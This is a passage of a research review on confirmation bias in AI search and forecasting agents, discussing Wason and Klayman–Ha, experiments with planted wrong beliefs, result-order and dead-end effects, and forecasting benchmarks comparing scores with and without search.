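A test that fits the current guess isn't necessarily a soft one. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, distinguish between testing cases where the guess predicts a No and testing cases that are likely to prove the guess wrong. In Wason's game these amount to the same thing, but only because his rule was broader than most people's guesses. Suppose a player guesses that the numbers go up in twos:

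| True rule | Can a triple that fits the guess refute it? | Can a triple that breaks the guess refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits the rule |
| Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit the rule | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits the rule |
| Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit the rule | No |

In the last row, the true rule is narrower than the guess, so a player who tried only triples that break the guess would hear No every time and never discover the mistake.

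Players don't know which row they are in, but Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are often more likely to expose an error when the thing to be predicted is rare and the guess covers about the right number of cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies will go bankrupt, and an analyst's rule picks out 50 companies, 30 of them correctly. The other 20 picks are wrong, so checking a company the rule picked has a 40% chance of exposing an error. The rule also misses 20 bankruptcies among the remaining 950 companies, so checking one of those has only about a 2% chance. Wason's game doesn't meet the second condition, because the guess (numbers that go up in twos) covers far fewer triples than the actual rule (numbers that increase).

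Klayman and Ha also describe the experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues that introduced the DAX and MED labels. People did much better with the labels, yet they ran even fewer tests where they expected a No. People treated DAX and MED as two separate guesses and looked for examples of each.

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are "generally broad". The rule "at least one odd number" does cover seven triples in eight, but "all cubes" covers only about one in 11,000. If a model guesses "all odd" when the rule is "all prime", then 9, 15, 21 is a good test because the answer will be No, which refutes the guess, yet the ratio counts it as compatible. The low ratios show that models mostly try triples that fit their guesses, but not how often those triples could have refuted them.

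*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) addresses this problem by having 12 newer models play a game in which they guess a hidden category. A model's first guess is usually too narrow, so it has to test items outside that guess. For example, it might see three vertebrates when the category is "animal". Another model judged how each guess related to the hidden category, and the researchers used these judgments to work out which tests had really refuted a guess.

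GPT-5.2-Chat, a reasoning model, won 75% of its 100 games, and 27% of its tests were positive. Models without extended reasoning used positive tests 66% to 82% of the time, and the best of them won 41% of its games. About half of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests refuted its current guess, compared with 18% for Llama-4-Maverick. So some newer models do test against their guesses, though small reasoning models still did badly, with GPT-5-Nano winning 12% of its games. Negative tests usually work better in this game, so these results don't show whether the stronger models would switch to positive tests when those work better.

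Models sometimes lost even when they chose good tests. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter.

### From rules to forecasts

The results give some reason to expect a forecasting agent to search mainly for what its first guess predicts it will find, especially if it uses an older or weaker model. The remedies are harder to apply to forecasting, because in these games an oracle answers every test immediately, usually correctly, and one answer can eliminate a guess for good. Wason noted that real life has no authority to rule on people's inferences. A forecasting agent does get an authoritative answer, but only when the event is settled. Until then, its news searches return articles that may be wrong, out of date or irrelevant.

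Klayman and Ha extend their argument to uncertain evidence of this kind, where no single result is conclusive and support can be as informative as contradiction. A sensible policy is to choose the test that should change the estimate most on average, in either direction.

Suppose an agent thinks a bill has a 70% chance of passing. It could search for a scheduled vote, which it would find 80% of the time if the bill will pass and 20% of the time if it won't. Or it could search for critics. Most bills have them, so it would find some 60% of the time if the bill will pass and 80% of the time if it won't.

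| Search | New estimate if it finds something | New estimate if it finds nothing | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduled vote | 90% | 37% | 25 points |
| Critics of the bill | 64% | 82% | 8 points |

Only the search for a vote can bring the forecast below 50%, although the search for critics sounds more like an attempt to prove it wrong. An agent told to look for the opposite case could therefore choose the weaker test. The search for a vote helps only if the agent lowers its estimate when it finds no vote.

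## Which searches a model runs and which pages it opens

A player in Wason's number game is told the result of every test, but a search agent can go wrong when it writes queries, chooses which pages to open or settles on an answer. Xiao and Yu designed an experiment to tell these failures apart. Their agents looked up fictional facts instead of forecasting, but the logs cover every step from the first query to the final answer.

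### A wrong belief before the first search

Xiao and Yu wrote a program that generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each a collection of 19 to 29 documents about invented people, events and organisations. A typical document is about 18 words long. Ten models from five developers answered questions about these worlds. Because the facts were invented, no model could know the answers in advance.

The agent has two tools. A keyword search returns up to three documents with short snippets, and a reader opens one document in full. Each search or opened document uses one call from a fixed budget, and an agent with no calls left has to answer.

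In the experiment on planted beliefs, each model worked through 200 worlds, and the budget was eight calls. In one world, the question is "Who was the author of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables?" Three documents support the right answer, Dagny Vantiel, and three support a wrong one, Maren Corvane. The agent has some basis for choosing, because the documents for Vantiel are firsthand records from the time and those for Corvane were written later.

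In the control condition, the agent gets only the question. In the wrong-belief condition, the user adds, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and then asks, "can you check?"

The documents that support Vantiel are the disconfirming evidence. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the agent's searches returned any of them, whether the agent opened at least one, and whether it gave the planted answer anyway. Each arrow in the table runs from the control condition to the wrong-belief condition.

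| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned disconfirming evidence | Agent opened it | Wrong candidate named after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
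| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison.

The two GPT-5.6 models failed at the search stage. With a wrong belief planted, Sol usually didn't find evidence against it. The share of trials in which it opened such evidence fell by 42.5 points, and its accuracy fell by almost exactly as much. In the 66 wrong-belief trials where Sol did open such evidence, it never gave the planted answer.

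With the planted belief, Qwen3-Next usually found disconfirming documents but didn't open them. When its search results included such a document, it opened one 39% of the time, compared with 77% in the control condition. It may still have got some information from the unopened documents, since a snippet can show which candidate a document supports.

GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly went wrong after opening the evidence. GLM-5 opened it about as often with the planted belief as without it, but with the belief it then named the wrong candidate in a quarter of the trials where it had opened the evidence. Those errors account for roughly 18 of the 21 points it lost. Sending such a model to more opposing evidence may not help, and an added instruction to look for it lowered MiniMax's accuracy.

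Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 scored one or two points higher with the wrong belief than without it, a difference within the range of chance. General ability doesn't seem to explain why some models lost more accuracy than others. Sol, the stronger of the two GPT-5.6 models, lost far more than Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models.

### Queries that repeat the planted name

Luna's search became so one-sided because it often put the name the user had suggested into its queries. When the user had suggested the wrong candidate, 79% of Luna's queries contained that candidate's name, compared with 14% in the control condition. For Sol, the figures were 68% and 15%. The share of Luna's result pages with more documents for the wrong candidate than for the right one rose from 40% in the control condition to 84%.

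A keyword search for "Maren Corvane" favours documents that contain those words. The search tool returns at most three documents and the world contains three that support Corvane, so one such query could return only supporting documents. Xiao and Yu note that they can't tell whether a model prefers supporting evidence or is simply repeating a name from the prompt. On the real web, a search for Corvane might also find an article correcting the misattribution, but in these worlds the documents for the two sides were deliberately written with different vocabulary.

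Searching for the suggested name is a positive test, and it works poorly here because every world contains documents that support the wrong candidate. The search will find support even though the belief is false. A better query would be "author Tannerholt Meridian Tables", which doesn't favour either candidate.

The agent probably has less opportunity to make this mistake on a binary forecasting question. An agent forecasting whether WorldAtlas would relabel the Gulf of Mexico would search for much the same keywords whether it leaned towards Yes or No. The risk is greater on questions with many possible answers, such as who will win an election, where the agent can search by name for the candidate it thinks will win.

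Repeating the name isn't always harmful. Opus 5 included the name in 29% of its queries, up from 16% in the control condition, with no detected loss of accuracy.

The agents may also have been trusting the user rather than defending a belief. When the user suggested the correct answer, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points, a detectable gain in seven of the nine models. Luna had both the largest gain from correct suggestions (30.5 points) and the largest loss from wrong ones (43.5 points), so users' suggestions would raise its accuracy on average if more than about 59% of them were right. Trusting the user would be reasonable for an agent whose users are usually right, though checking the suggestion properly would be better still.

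### When the guess is the model's own

A forecasting agent usually starts with its own guess, not a user's. In one of Xiao and Yu's conditions, the agent had to state an initial hypothesis in one sentence before searching. Accuracy changed by −6 to +9.5 points from the control condition, depending on the model. The only change they could detect was GLM-5's gain of 9.5 points.

This is the experiment's most relevant result for forecasting, and it gives no sign that making a guess harms the search that follows. But it's a weak test, because a model asked who wrote a book that doesn't exist has almost no basis for a guess, so its guess probably matched neither candidate. If so, even a one-sided search couldn't have found documents supporting the guess, because the collection had none. The collection always had three documents supporting the name the user suggested.

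In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) used real questions, for which a model's wrong guess can be plausible. The questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They first had each model answer without searching and kept a wrong answer. If a model hadn't given one, they used the answer to a similar question. They then inserted the wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had already said, "My best guess without searching is [answer], but I'm not sure." The model then searched as usual.

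The results below are for two fairly small open models on 100 questions.

| | Qwen3.5, no guess | Qwen3.5, wrong guess | Nemotron, no guess | Nemotron, wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer names the wrong guess | 2% | 10% | 3% | 21% |
| Final answer is correct | 29% | 26% | 13% | 19% |
| Share of answer-bearing pages found | 50% | 51% | 25% | 31% |
| Runs that opened an answer-bearing page | 31% | 29% | 9% | 14% |

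The wrong guess appeared in more final answers, but it had little effect on what the agents found. Qwen3.5's queries mentioned it 9 percentage points more often, and Nemotron's mentioned it 2 points more often. Of the first 50 pages that Qwen3.5 retrieved, 52% also appeared in a run without the guess. Two runs without any guess shared 51%, so the guess changed the pages no more than rerunning the agent did.

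The guess also didn't clearly make the agents less accurate. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell by 3 points, but it differed by 4 points between identical runs without a guess. Nemotron's accuracy rose even though it repeated the wrong guess more often, so those repeats must have replaced other wrong answers or missing answers.

Nemotron may have repeated the wrong guess simply because it found nothing better. None of its 21 runs that ended with the wrong guess had found an answer-bearing page, and an agent that has to answer without useful evidence may as well give the guess already in the conversation. Qwen3.5's runs look more worrying. Eight of the ten that ended with the wrong guess had found an answer-bearing page, but only three had opened one. Ten runs are too few to settle much, though. Nemotron's behaviour also changed in a smaller experiment with different settings, where it repeated the wrong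 guess in none of 25 runs, but most of those runs ended without a usable answer.

In that smaller experiment, the researchers also put a page containing the answer at the top of the first list of results. Even so, agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. Nemotron did so slightly more often with the wrong guess than without it, and Qwen3.5 slightly less often. Agents therefore often leave a useful page unopened even without a stated guess, so an unopened page in a forecasting log is poor evidence of confirmation bias unless there is a comparable run without the guess.

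Pagadala and colleagues also compared guesses from the user with guesses from the model. The two models adopted a wrong guess in 20% of runs when it came from the user and 15% when it came from the model itself, but the two kinds of guess were worded differently. When the wording was the same, the average difference disappeared, although Qwen3.5 adopted the user's guess more often and Nemotron adopted its own more often. The phrasing may therefore explain some of what looks like trust in the user.

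How much a starting belief matters may also depend on how plausible it is. In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) gave different starting beliefs to a research agent built on GPT-4o, a much older model, and measured what share of the claims it accepted were contradicted by evidence it collected later. The share was 24% when the agent started from the most plausible of five alternatives and 46% when it started from the least plausible. Some of this gap would appear even with an unbiased agent, because an implausible belief is more likely to be wrong and so gives later evidence more to contradict.

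### Does searching from a hunch mean seeking confirmation?

Models can search from their own ideas even when they haven't stated a guess. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traces the key information in each query to where it first appeared, either in the model's own reasoning or in a search result. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions, more than half of every model's queries started from its own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% late in the search. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the model used it in the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

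An agent has to base its queries on something, and a good hunch can save a lot of searching. A detective who checks a suspect's alibi is also searching from a hypothesis. This is a problem only if the agent keeps the hypothesis after a search shows it is wrong.

In one *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and let six models search the irrelevant and misleading ones that remained. The models had answered an average of 26% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without search tools, but only 6% when they searched these documents.

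*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and fail when they can't. But an agent that protected its first guess would have kept its correct guesses after a fruitless search and scored close to 26%. These agents seem to have dropped many of their correct guesses or failed to answer at all, so if anything they gave up their guesses too easily.

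Giving up a guess after an empty search can be sensible, since the lack of results is some evidence against it. Here, though, the researchers had made sure that this inference would be wrong. A forecasting agent faces a milder version of this problem when its search tool hides recent pages or covers a topic poorly.

### The order of the results

The order of search results can also influence an agent. In one of the worlds Xiao and Yu used to test this, the question was "Who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003?" The first page of results always contained the same three documents. One named Ines Ashdown, the right answer, one named Maren Morrow, and one was irrelevant. Only the order of the two relevant documents changed. The agent could make three calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

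Putting the wrong candidate's document first made agents more likely to choose that candidate. Xiao and Yu detected this effect in nine of the ten models, ranging from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax M2.5. For Fable 5, even the direction of the effect was uncertain because responses were missing. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, so agents did not have to search, the order made almost no difference for any model except Qwen3-Next, where the effect was 7.5 points.

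Some agents were influenced by which candidate came first because they stopped reading. When the wrong candidate came first, Opus 5 opened the right candidate's document in only 58 of 200 trials. It never chose the wrong candidate in those 58 trials, but it did in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax opened the right candidate's document in 181 trials and still chose the wrong candidate in 66% of them.

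The comparison with the full-evidence prompt doesn't isolate the effect of searching. An agent that searched once and opened both relevant documents had one document for each answer, while the full-evidence prompt contained three for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Order is more likely to matter when the model has little else to base its answer on, so the difference may be due as much to the balance of evidence as to searching.

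Many agents declined to break the tie. In one Stellenbrook trial, Haiku 4.5 opened both documents and reported that they named different people, but didn't choose between them. GLM-5 declined in 89% of its trials, which helps explain why its order effect was so small. A forecasting agent can give a probability near 50%, which is better than picking a side or refusing to answer. Experiments that require a single name can't measure how far the order would move that probability.

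The size of the effect also depends on the experimental setup. For Opus 5, it was 7 points in one early version, 36 in the next and 26 in the final one. The direction was the same for all ten models in every version, so it is more trustworthy than any particular number.

### Dead ends

An agent that has spent ten steps on a bad lead may keep following it. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions that take four documents to answer, such as "Which organization was founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials?" The right path goes through a delegation and then its leader, Dagny Hollman, who founded Cobalt Laboratories. Another path goes through the organising committee to an unrelated company and never reaches the answer.

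The researchers filled the agent's history with ten made-up steps along the wrong path, then let it make 12 calls of its own. For comparison, some agents received ten steps of similar length about irrelevant documents. The researchers counted an agent as having changed direction if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the right path.

With no history, every agent changed direction in every trial. The irrelevant history affected only Qwen3-Next, which changed direction in 87% of trials. With the dead-end history, Qwen3-Next did so in 23.5%. Seven of the other eight models tested were 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to change direction after the dead-end history than after the irrelevant one, and MiniMax was unaffected. So a record of failed work can keep an agent from changing direction for reasons other than the record's length, though the effect was modest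 for most models.

In people, this kind of persistence is often attributed to the sunk cost effect, a reluctance to abandon something they have already invested in. If the same effect explained the agents' persistence, they should be more reluctant to abandon their own work than someone else's. To test this, Xiao and Yu gave agents identical notes on the dead end, described either as their own work or as a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in any model. Qwen3-Next was, if anything, 8 points less likely to change direction when the notes were described as a previous assistant's.

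That contrasts with the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which Gemma stuck to a visible answer when it was presented as Gemma's own but not when it was presented as another model's. The tasks differ in many ways, but one possible reason is that search notes contain names and leads that a model can follow up whoever wrote them, while a bare answer contains none. For an agent that works from summaries of its earlier searches, deleting old leads might therefore help more than changing their stated author.

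Agents also get stuck on wrong leads without any planted history. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined runs by four agent designs, all using OpenAI's o3, on 300 questions from the original BrowseComp benchmark. They labelled a run as showing confirmation bias if misleading early results led the agent to focus at least half of its queries on one wrong candidate. In their example, the right answer was a Kenyan actor, but the agent kept searching for Filipina actresses.

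Between 7% and 10% of runs met this definition, depending on the design. Searches too generic to narrow down the answer were much more common, at 34% to 59%. The threshold of half the queries is arbitrary, and an agent could fixate on a wrong candidate for a shorter time and still miss the answer. Even so, vague searching was a bigger problem for that model than sticking to one wrong answer.

### How agents search outside experiments

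In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests that outside users' agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into about 4 million sessions and took a sample of those with two to ten queries. A language model then labelled how each query in the sample differed from the one before it. A second model agreed with 95% of the labels it checked.

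| Change from the previous query | Share of changes | Average overlap between the two sets of results |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to another aspect of the topic | 37% | 7% |
| Repeats the query almost exactly | 32% | 78% |
| Narrows the query | 22% | 23% |
| Broadens the query | 9% | 23% |

Agents mostly refine their queries or switch to closely related ones and seldom broaden them, a pattern Ning and colleagues call a "drill-down" bias. When agents did broaden a query, they narrowed it again in the next step almost half the time. When they were looking for a fact, near-repeats became more common as the search went on, reaching 43% of query changes by the ninth step.

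Near-repeat searches mostly waste calls, but they could also distort a forecast if the agent counts the same article more than once. Switching to another aspect of the topic finds far more new material. It was also the most common change overall, so "drill-down" describes only part of what these agents do.

On average, 54% of the new words in a query had already appeared in documents returned earlier in the session. This is compatible with the finding in *LiveBrowseComp* that most queries start from the model's own reasoning, because a query can borrow several words from an article while its central name or idea comes from the model. A word can also appear in both a query and an earlier document by coincidence.

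The logs don't record whether the agents' answers were right, so they can't show whether the habit did any harm. They also don't record the agents' first guesses, and the labels don't distinguish queries likely to find supporting evidence from queries likely to find opposing evidence. An agent that moved from one aspect of a topic to another could still have been looking only for reasons to expect a Yes.

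A forecaster is often right to narrow a search, for instance from general news about a bill to a scheduled vote. Broadening matters more when the forecaster has misunderstood what the outcome depends on, as in the four WorldAtlas runs that overlooked the point about static maps.

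## What search does to forecasts of real events

In most of the search experiments above, the agent could find a document that contained the answer. No such document exists when a model forecasts a real event, so researchers measure how much search helps by comparing the model's scores on the same questions with and without search.

### Scores with and without search

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) compiled 287 questions dated July 1, 2026, for *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, on subjects such as company earnings, interest rates and film openings. They ran the test after the outcomes were known, but tried to limit the agents to material published before July. Eight models answered the questions in four settings: without search, with an archive of about 20 million news pages, with a live web search that screened out later material, and with both.

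The first four columns of numbers in the table are Brier Index scores (higher is better). The last two columns are averages per question when the models had both sources.

| Model | No search | News archive | Web search | Both | Searches | Pages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
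| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 19.2 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 5.1 | 0.6 |

Search raised every model's score in every setting, by an average of 3.4 points with both sources, but the scores were still low. About 62% of the questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who knew that in advance and answered 62% to every question would have scored 51.5. Without search, two of the eight models did no better than that.

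Polymarket had prices for 54 of the questions. Without search, every model did worse than the market price, but three models did slightly better than it when they had both sources.

Search doesn't always improve the score, though. In an earlier test with 232 questions dated March 1, 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54.1 without search, 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with web search. That test allowed only 20 searches and page reads per question, while the same model used an average of 33 in the July test, so it may have reached the limit before it found the information it needed.

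### Where search makes forecasts worse

Wang and colleagues also looked at individual questions, counting a question as badly forecast if the models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Search turned bad forecasts into good ones on 41 questions and good forecasts into bad ones on 11. On another 76, the forecasts were bad with or without search.

In one case, search corrected the models' forecasts of whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.5% in July. The bank had a long record of leaving the rate alone, and without search the models gave another hold a 60% to 83% chance. With search, they found that the rate committee had split at its last vote, that the governor had given new guidance and that inflation was speeding up. They all put the chance of a hold at 30% or lower, and the bank raised the rate. The runs with and without search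 were separate, so no model was revising an estimate it had already stated, but every model departed from the historical pattern when it had good evidence that the pattern was ending.

Web search made forecasts worse on whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by September 15, which it didn't. With the news archive alone, no model gave the launch more than a 40% chance. With web search alone, four models gave it 50% to 75%. Two of those four relied on a launch window shared second-hand on social media, even though the head of the programme had more recently said the launch would come at the end of 2026 or later.

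Sometimes the expert forecasts that models find through search are wrong. The models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. Some models had found more pessimistic forecasts and treated them as unlikely. Going with a near-unanimous industry forecast is usually sensible, so this was not necessarily confirmation bias.

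Lee and colleagues found a similar mix of help and harm in TimeSeek, their test on Kalshi markets. Its ten models each forecast every market at five dates between its opening and its close, which gives 50 combinations of model and date. Their measure compares a model's Brier score with the market's:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A skill of 0 means the model did as well as the market price, and a negative skill means it did worse. Search improved the overall skill of all ten models but lowered skill in 6 of the 50 combinations. Three of those six came just after the market opened, and none came just before it closed. That makes sense if early coverage is mostly guesswork and late coverage is close to reporting the result. But Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and some of the drops were small. For example, GPT-5.2's skill at opening fell from 0.125 to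 0.085, which could easily be chance.

The effect of search also depended on the subject of the question. Search helped all ten models on macroeconomics and sport but hurt seven of them on politics. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search, but with search its skill was −0.484, meaning its Brier score was about 48% worse than the market's. Search doesn't always hurt forecasts about politics. The newer models tested by Wang and colleagues gained about 2 points on politics with search, though they lost 0.7 on geopolitics. Wang and colleagues suggest that geopolitics is difficult because so much of the coverage is commentary and competing predictions.

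Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Hindcast* using a very different source, old Reddit posts. Letting agents search these posts improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine open models tested, but searching made forecasts worse where Reddit offered only speculation. The test favored search, because Ye and colleagues kept only markets where an automated check had found strong support on Reddit for the outcome that later occurred.

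### Rumours and recent headlines

Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, studied how news can mislead a model that doesn't choose its own searches. They asked four models 150 questions, first without any news and then with up to ten news snippets. Averaged over the models, the snippets raised accuracy on finance from 47% to 59% and lowered it on entertainment from 63% to 49%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 64% to 62%. The changes for each subject are uncertain because each had only 25 questions.

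In one example, a model forecast whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, the model answered No with 85% confidence. After it saw headlines from April and May suggesting that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%, it answered Yes with 65% confidence. The tariffs didn't rise that far. Newspapers print headlines like these both when an increase is coming and when it isn't, so the headlines should have changed the forecast only a little.

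Karkar and Chopra also describe a recency bias, in which a model gives the latest headlines more weight than longer-term patterns. In their example, a model read about record highs and changed its answer on whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13 from No to Yes, with 54% confidence. This example is weaker, because 54% is close to even odds, and even odds are reasonable for that question. Karkar and Chopra give one example of each mistake and don't count how often either occurred.

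In these cases the model changed its forecast too much because of weak evidence, which is roughly the opposite of protecting its first guess. A model can make both kinds of mistake, for example by ignoring a good objection on one question and giving too much weight to a rumour on the next.

### Separating research from judgment

An agent that forecasts badly may have missed the important evidence or found it and misjudged it. FutureSearch built a benchmark, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), that helps to tell these failures apart. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes the benchmark's 1,417 questions, which FutureSearch wrote in October 2025 and resolved that December. FutureSearch saved an average of about 10,100 web pages per question at the time. Agents search these pages instead of the live web, so they all have access to the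 same material and researchers can rerun any forecast.

Liptay and colleagues tested four models under two conditions. In one, the models acted as agents and did their own research. In the other, they received summaries of research that someone else had gathered and couldn't search further. The table gives the models' Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | Own research | Fixed summaries |
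|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus 4.6 was the best forecaster when it did its own research, but Gemini was better when both had the same summaries. So Opus's lead seems to come from finding better evidence rather than judging it better. The other three models scored about the same either way.

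The comparison is imperfect because an agent doing its own research can read a whole page and follow up on a doubt, while a model given only summaries can't. The prompt also mattered. With the same summaries and a prompt containing forecasting advice, Gemini scored 0.129, about as good as Opus with its own research. The advice made no difference to Opus when it did its own research.

### A forecast of a strike in Nigeria

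Liptay and colleagues then had expert human forecasters review 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts. They chose the forecasts that scored worst, either outright or relative to a stronger forecasting system. The experts found serious reasoning errors in 24 of the 130.

One of these was about the Academic Staff Union of Universities in Nigeria. The question was whether the union would start a nationwide strike lasting at least seven days between October 15 and December 31, 2025. It had begun a two-week warning strike on October 13, two days too early to count. The agent's research went like this:

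1. It searched for news about the strike and learned that talks with the government had made progress on five of the union's seven demands.
2. One of its notes wrongly concluded that the warning strike had already settled the question as Yes. The agent then checked the dates, corrected the mistake and started looking for signs of a new strike.
3. It read an article quoting the union's president, Chris Piwuna. In its notes, it recorded that the union would meet again after the two weeks. It also recorded his warning that the next strike "will be total and there will be no going back".
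4. It found that many union branches had voted to continue the strike and that the national executive was about to meet.
5. In its final analysis, it described an indefinite strike as the next step in a planned sequence and quoted the "no going back" line. It left out the point about the union meeting first. It forecast 72%.

The union suspended the warning strike on October 22 and signed an agreement with the government in December. No qualifying strike took place. FutureSearch's stronger system had forecast a 30% chance of one, partly because the union usually gives the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike.

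Liptay and colleagues say the agent mistook a bargaining threat for a commitment. It had paraphrased the hedge correctly but then ignored it, so it seems to have weighed the evidence selectively.

But the hedge was weaker than it first appears, because Piwuna said the union would meet "to decide when to begin an indefinite and comprehensive strike action", not whether to begin one. The agent may not have lost much by leaving it out. The final analysis also kept other evidence against a strike, including the progress in the talks. And if 72% was a good forecast, there was still a 28% chance of no strike.

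It's also hard to say that the agent was protecting a first guess, because it gave no probability until the end. A second run made the same error and forecast 75%, so the omission probably wasn't due to chance. But Liptay and colleagues kept only cases where both runs made the same error, so we can infer little from the match about how common such errors are.

A single trace can therefore show that an agent found a piece of evidence and left it out of its final analysis, but not that the omission changed the forecast or that the agent would have been more careful with evidence on the other side. To test whether the omission changed the forecast, researchers could restart the agent many times from just before its final analysis, with and without a reminder of the hedge, and compare the forecasts. To test for bias, they could count how often agents drop evidence that supports their final answer.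 If agents drop it as often as they drop evidence against that answer, the problem is forgetfulness rather than bias.

In another of the 24 cases, the agent failed at the research stage. The question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. The agent ran 17 searches, mostly about bill numbers and procedure, and forecast 30% because the house had repeatedly scheduled votes on the bill without holding them. None of the searches mentioned climate or COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, the agent found the COP30 connection through a broader search but still forecast only 35%.

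### What agents investigate when they forecast

Agents search differently when they have to forecast. In *RAP*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) let models search a collection of AI papers up to 20 times. For some questions, the models had to say whether a topic's share of the papers in its field had risen or fallen in the latest half-year. For others, they had to forecast whether it would rise or fall in the next one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

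| | GPT-6 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing, accuracy without → with search | 52% → 73% | 49% → 64% | 49% → 64% | 50% → 55% |
| Forecasting, accuracy without → with search | 53% → 53% | 50% → 48% | 49% → 45% | 50% → 47% |
| Searches when describing / forecasting | 16.6 / 11.9 | 14.9 / 13.1 | 19.8 / 18.8 | 16.4 / 11.0 |
| Results from the last six months, describing / forecasting | 51% / 70% | 45% / 59% | 44% / 57% | 30% / 72% |

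Search made the models much better at describing what had just happened but did not improve their forecasts. When forecasting, they ran fewer searches and saw mostly recent papers.

Wu and colleagues tested whether this narrower search caused the poor forecasts by swapping the search histories, so that a model answered the forecasting question using the research it had done for the descriptive one. Three of the four models forecast slightly worse with the broader research. Only gpt-oss-120b did better, and its results are harder to interpret because it often failed to give a valid answer.

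A better explanation may be that the models expected recent trends to continue when many of those trends were about to reverse. In a further test with rise-or-fall questions, the models described the latest change before making their forecast. GPT-6 Sol would have been right only about 44% of the time if it had always forecast the same direction it described. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and gpt-oss-120b did forecast the direction they had described on more than 95% of these questions.

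Chance alone can produce reversals like these. Suppose a topic's share varies at random around a fixed level. If it rises from the first half-year to the second, the second was probably unusually high, and the share will fall in the third half-year two times out of three. So an agent can research a recent trend thoroughly, describe it correctly and still forecast worse than a coin flip if it assumes the trend will continue.

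The models also lost information between reading the papers and drawing a conclusion. Wu and colleagues took the papers each model had found and calculated what they implied about the recent change. For Qwen3.8-27B, this calculation was right 76% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 64% of the time. The calculation used topic labels that the model couldn't see, so the model had a harder task. Still, the gap appeared on questions about the past, where the model had no forecast to defend.

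### Fewer searches, better calibration

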